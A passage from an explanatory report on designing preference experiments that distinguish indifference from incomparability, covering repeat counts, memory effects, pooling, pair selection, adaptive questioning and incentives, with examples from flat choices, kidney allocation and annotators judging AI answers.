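| A+ or B? | A+ | Cannot rank | Cannot tell | Cannot rank |
| B+ or A? | B+ | Cannot rank | B+ | Cannot rank |
| A++ or B? | A++ | Cannot rank | A++ | Cannot rank |
| Which of A, A+ and B would you accept? | A+ | A+ and B | A+ and B | A+ and B |
| How do A and B compare? | Equal | Cannot rank | Equal | Cannot rank |
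| Pay to postpone choosing between A+ and B? | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| You have B. Switch to A+? | Yes | Either | Either | Either |
| A+ or B, two weeks later? | A+ | Either | Either | A+, if she has worked it out |
| A, B or C? | C | Any of them | C | C |

The question about A+ and B identifies the indifferent person. Improving B as well, or improving A twice, identifies the person with a threshold.

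The fourth person is a bigger problem because she answers most of the questions exactly as the undecided person does, even though A and B are equally good for her. Only the last two rows can separate them, and neither is reliable. Over two weeks, the undecided person might adopt an exchange rate or always take the quieter flat, and either way her answers would become stable.

The compromise separates the two people only if the undecided one considers extreme weights. Someone who finds every weight on quiet from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable ranks C above both A and B, so she takes C as well. She ranks a flat with a gain of g and a loss of l above another only if 0.3g is at least 0.7l, and the fourth person's rule rearranges to the same condition. The two people can therefore rank the same pairs of flats, so asking which pairs they can rank will not separate them. Their forced choices can also match,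 because varying weights and errors in judgement can produce the same choice frequencies.

The team could help each person compare by asking how much light she would give up for a point of quiet. It could then use her rate to predict her answers to new pairs, and ask again a week later. The fourth person should say about one for one each time and agree with the rankings her rate implies. The undecided person might also name a rate, but hers should shift from week to week, or depend on whether she thought about quiet or light first.

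The team could also ask people what they meant by "cannot rank". Nielsen and Rigotti's wording, "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2", fits both people who have a ranking they haven't found and people who have none. Of the participants who gave that answer, 75 per cent explained that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which suggests the first, and 17 per cent that they didn't know how to compare the gambles, which suggests the second. But few people choose their words that carefully, and nobody has checked whether the two groups behave differently later.

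### How many repeats

Suppose the team has only forced choices between A+ and B. An indifferent person who sometimes slips picks A+ 90 per cent of the time. An undecided person whose weight on quiet varies picks it 71 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. If p₀ and p₁ are these two rates, the number of repeats needed to tell the two people apart is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

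The 1.645 limits the chance of calling an indifferent person undecided to 5 per cent, and the 1.282 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undecided one. The test then needs about 32 repeats. If the undecided person chooses by tossing a fair coin, p₁ is 0.5 and about 9 repeats are enough.

The formula is an approximation, and picks come in whole numbers, so the exact error rates differ slightly:

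| Repeats | Call her undecided if she picks the unimproved flat at least | Indifferent people misjudged | Undecided people detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, against a coin-tosser | 3 times | 5.3% | 91% |
| 20, against 71 per cent | 5 times | 4.3% | 73% |
| 32, against 71 per cent | 7 times | 3.6% | 86% |
| 40, against 71 per cent | 8 times | 4.2% | 93% |

The larger kidney study has time for 20 repeats of a pair, which is too few for the harder case. But the combined study has two improved pairs, so repeating each one 20 times gives 40 repeats.

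A rate of 71 per cent is plausible for judgements of AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators who had first called one answer "slightly better" chose the same side again 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for "much better". If someone picks her usual favourite 71 per cent of the time on each occasion, two of her choices will match 0.71² + 0.29² = 58.8 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the 58.6 per cent figure comes from only 29 comparisons by several people.

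The calculation also assumes that the team knows the indifferent person's 90 per cent rate in advance. If the team has to estimate that rate from another pair that she can certainly rank, it needs about 73 repeats of each pair, or 21 of each if the comparison is with a coin-tosser. The other pair must also be as hard to read as A+ and B. A+ and A are too easy, because they differ in one number and almost everyone gets them right. The team also cannot use an error rate from another kind of task. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between options with valuations of them. It states that there is no prior reason to expect equal noise in the two, and its data seem to contradict the idea.

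Memory makes repeats less informative. Suppose a participant copies her previous answer with probability m and otherwise decides afresh. Her n answers are then worth only about

$$n\,\frac{1-m}{1+m}$$

independent ones. If she copies half the time, the team needs 96 repeats instead of 32, or 27 instead of 9. If she always copies, everything after the first answer is worthless. Copying also biases the result, since an undecided person who repeats her first pick looks as if she has a firm preference.

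In the larger kidney study, people gave their less usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on questions chosen to divide opinion, and at most 1 per cent of the time on the others. Someone who answered a question twenty times by tossing a coin would average about 41 per cent. Most people were much more consistent than that, but the cause could be a ranking, a fixed completion rule or a good memory. They went back to correct an answer in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, so probably few of the changes were slips they noticed.

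Two flats with two scores each are easier to remember than two patients with five features each. The team could add a third score, such as distance from the station, that is the same for both flats in a pair but changes each time the pair appears. This disguises the repeats, but it only works if the distance doesn't affect how she weighs quiet against light.

A longer gap between sessions makes people less likely to copy their earlier answers, but it also allows more time for their preferences to change. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to one session made significantly different predictions from models fitted to another. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people in the forced treatment learned their own preferences during the experiment without any new information. The team should therefore compare the first week's answers with the second week's before combining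 them.

### What pooling assumes

One answer from each of 32 people can replace 32 answers from one person only if everyone has the same chance of picking A+. If 71 per cent of a crowd picks A+, everyone might be undecided, or 71 per cent might firmly prefer A+ and the rest firmly prefer B.

Pooling participants' answers can mislead even if everyone is indifferent between A and B. In the perceptual data that Xing analysed, some people were six times as sensitive to a given difference as others. An indifferent person who picks A+ over B 90 per cent of the time has log-odds of 2.2. Someone a sixth as sensitive has log-odds of 0.37 and picks A+ 59 per cent of the time. Their average is 75 per cent, close to the undecided person's 71 per cent. So the team should classify each participant from her own answers before counting how many fall into each group.

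### Which pairs to compare

If the team wants to fit the four-answer model from *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, it also has to choose the pairs with care. The paper describes each option by k known features, and each pair by the differences between the two options on those features. Its proof that the answers determine the model, apart from the ambiguities described earlier, relies on a condition with two requirements:

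1. The differences must vary enough to determine the conflict between the criteria, which takes at least k(k+1)/2 distinct ones.
2. At least one pair must appear again at another scale, for example with every difference doubled.

The number in the first requirement comes from how the model measures conflict. The squared conflict is a sum of products of feature differences, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, with one coefficient for each feature and one for each pair of features. A team can therefore meet the requirement by changing each feature alone and each pair of features together.

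The second requirement separates conflict from a general readiness to say "cannot rank". Doubling every difference doubles the conflict but leaves that readiness unchanged.

| Features | Changed alone | Changed in pairs | Distinct differences needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 |

The flats study already meets both requirements. A+ and A differ by (1,0), B+ and B by (0,1), and A and B by (4,−4), which makes three distinct differences. A++ and A differ by (2,0), which repeats the first difference at double the scale. *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences* reports a similar experiment, in which subjects compared pairs with varying amounts of conflict, and examines whether large trade-offs lead people to refuse or to lose confidence.

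With ten features, one person answering the 600 questions in the kidney timetable could see each of the 55 differences about eleven times. With a hundred features, asking about each difference once would take about 14 hours at ten seconds a question, so the team would have to spread the questions over many people and rely on the pooling assumption. These counts of differences assume that the team knows the exact probability of every answer, so they are not sample sizes. The proof assumes this many differences, but fewer might be enough in special cases.

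### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

A computer can shorten the study by choosing each question based on the answers so far. Flanigan and Si tested this on simulated people who weigh five features. Their method picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. When the simulated people could report conflict and indifference, the error in the learned weights (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions in one typical setting. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices and 0.34 when the method discarded undecided answers.

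Distinguishing conflict from indifference barely changed these results, so a developer who only wants the weights could offer a single "can't decide" button. But each simulated person has one fixed set of weights, and therefore a complete ranking, like the fourth person in the study. The simulations show that reports of difficulty help to locate an exchange rate that exists, but they cannot show what such reports reveal about someone who has no exchange rate.

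To separate the two conditions, the computer should ask questions on which they predict different answers. The indifferent and the undecided person both split evenly between A and B, so that choice doesn't help tell them apart. If the two conditions are equally likely beforehand, a forced choice between A+ and B gives about 0.04 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the condition with certainty.

Borderline decisions are also the useful ones when a team watches people instead of asking them questions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If she is often unsure who is having one, an observer can infer the probability at which she starts to treat, and from that how she weighs a missed case against a needless treatment. The observer needs to see more decisions if few of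 them fall near that probability, and can't learn how she weighs the two errors from any number of decisions if she is never unsure.

Laidlaw and Russell's doctor has one switching point, whereas the undecided person has two, as in the earlier list that compares B with flats at (q,2). If her weights range from 0.3 to 0.7, she switches at q values of about 3.7 and 11.3. If the computer starts with q between 2 and 14 and halves the remaining range each time, five error-free answers locate each switch to within half a point. The team can then choose an improvement that is small compared with the gap between the two switches, which removes the main guesswork from the small-improvement test.

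Choosing questions this way creates an incentive problem. If the team will carry out her choice on one of the questions she answers, she might misreport early on to steer later questions towards better flats. The team can prevent this by drawing that question from a list it fixed in advance.

### Incentives when nobody can receive the outcome

Paying out one randomly drawn choice gives people a reason to choose carefully from each menu, but lists of acceptable options are harder to reward. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies which shortlists a researcher can elicit with exact incentives while learning nothing else about a person's ranking. Under some natural conditions, only two qualify: her favourite acceptable product, and all the products she prefers to a fixed fallback. A list of her best three out of ten does not qualify. The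 theorem assumes a strict and complete ranking, so it offers no guarantee for people who are indifferent or undecided. The team would have to rely on small, imperfect bonuses like Bouacida's.

Judgements of AI answers raise a more basic difficulty, because an annotator gains nothing when a stranger receives the better answer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks annotators how much they would pay to move from the worse answer to the better one. The payment is hypothetical, but the paper cites evidence that hypothetical and real amounts are usually similar. However, its theory assumes complete preferences, and a single amount can't separate indifference from incomparability, because someone who would pay nothing to exchange either answer for the other may find them equal or be unable to rank them.

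Improved versions would still help separate indifference from incomparability. Suppose one translation is accurate but clumsy and another is graceful but loose. The team could correct one mistranslated word in the first and smooth one awkward phrase in the second, then ask annotators to compare each improved translation with the original version of the other. An annotator who found the originals equally good should pay something to exchange either one for the improved version of the other.

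The team could adapt Nielsen and Rigotti's scheme for answers that people want for themselves. They would tune a model to each annotator's judgements, leaving out every pair she said she could not rank, and then let her use the model for her own questions. This would give her the same incentives as the original scheme, with the same weaknesses, and it would not work for questions such as who should get a kidney.

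When the team cannot deliver outcomes, it can still require annotators to spend time on each answer. Flanigan and Si warn that people may overuse an undecided answer to save effort, and annotators who earn a fixed fee per pair have an incentive to do so. The study could ask for a short explanation with every answer. An annotator who ranks the pair would name what decided it, and one who cannot would name the considerations that conflict. If both explanations take equally long, answering "cannot rank" would no longer save time.

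The explanations would be useful data too, though not decisive. Flanigan and Si coded transcripts of 20 people talking through three kidney decisions each, and 18 of them at least once hedged, went back and forth or said the choice was hard. But someone who has an exchange rate and struggles to apply it would talk the same way.
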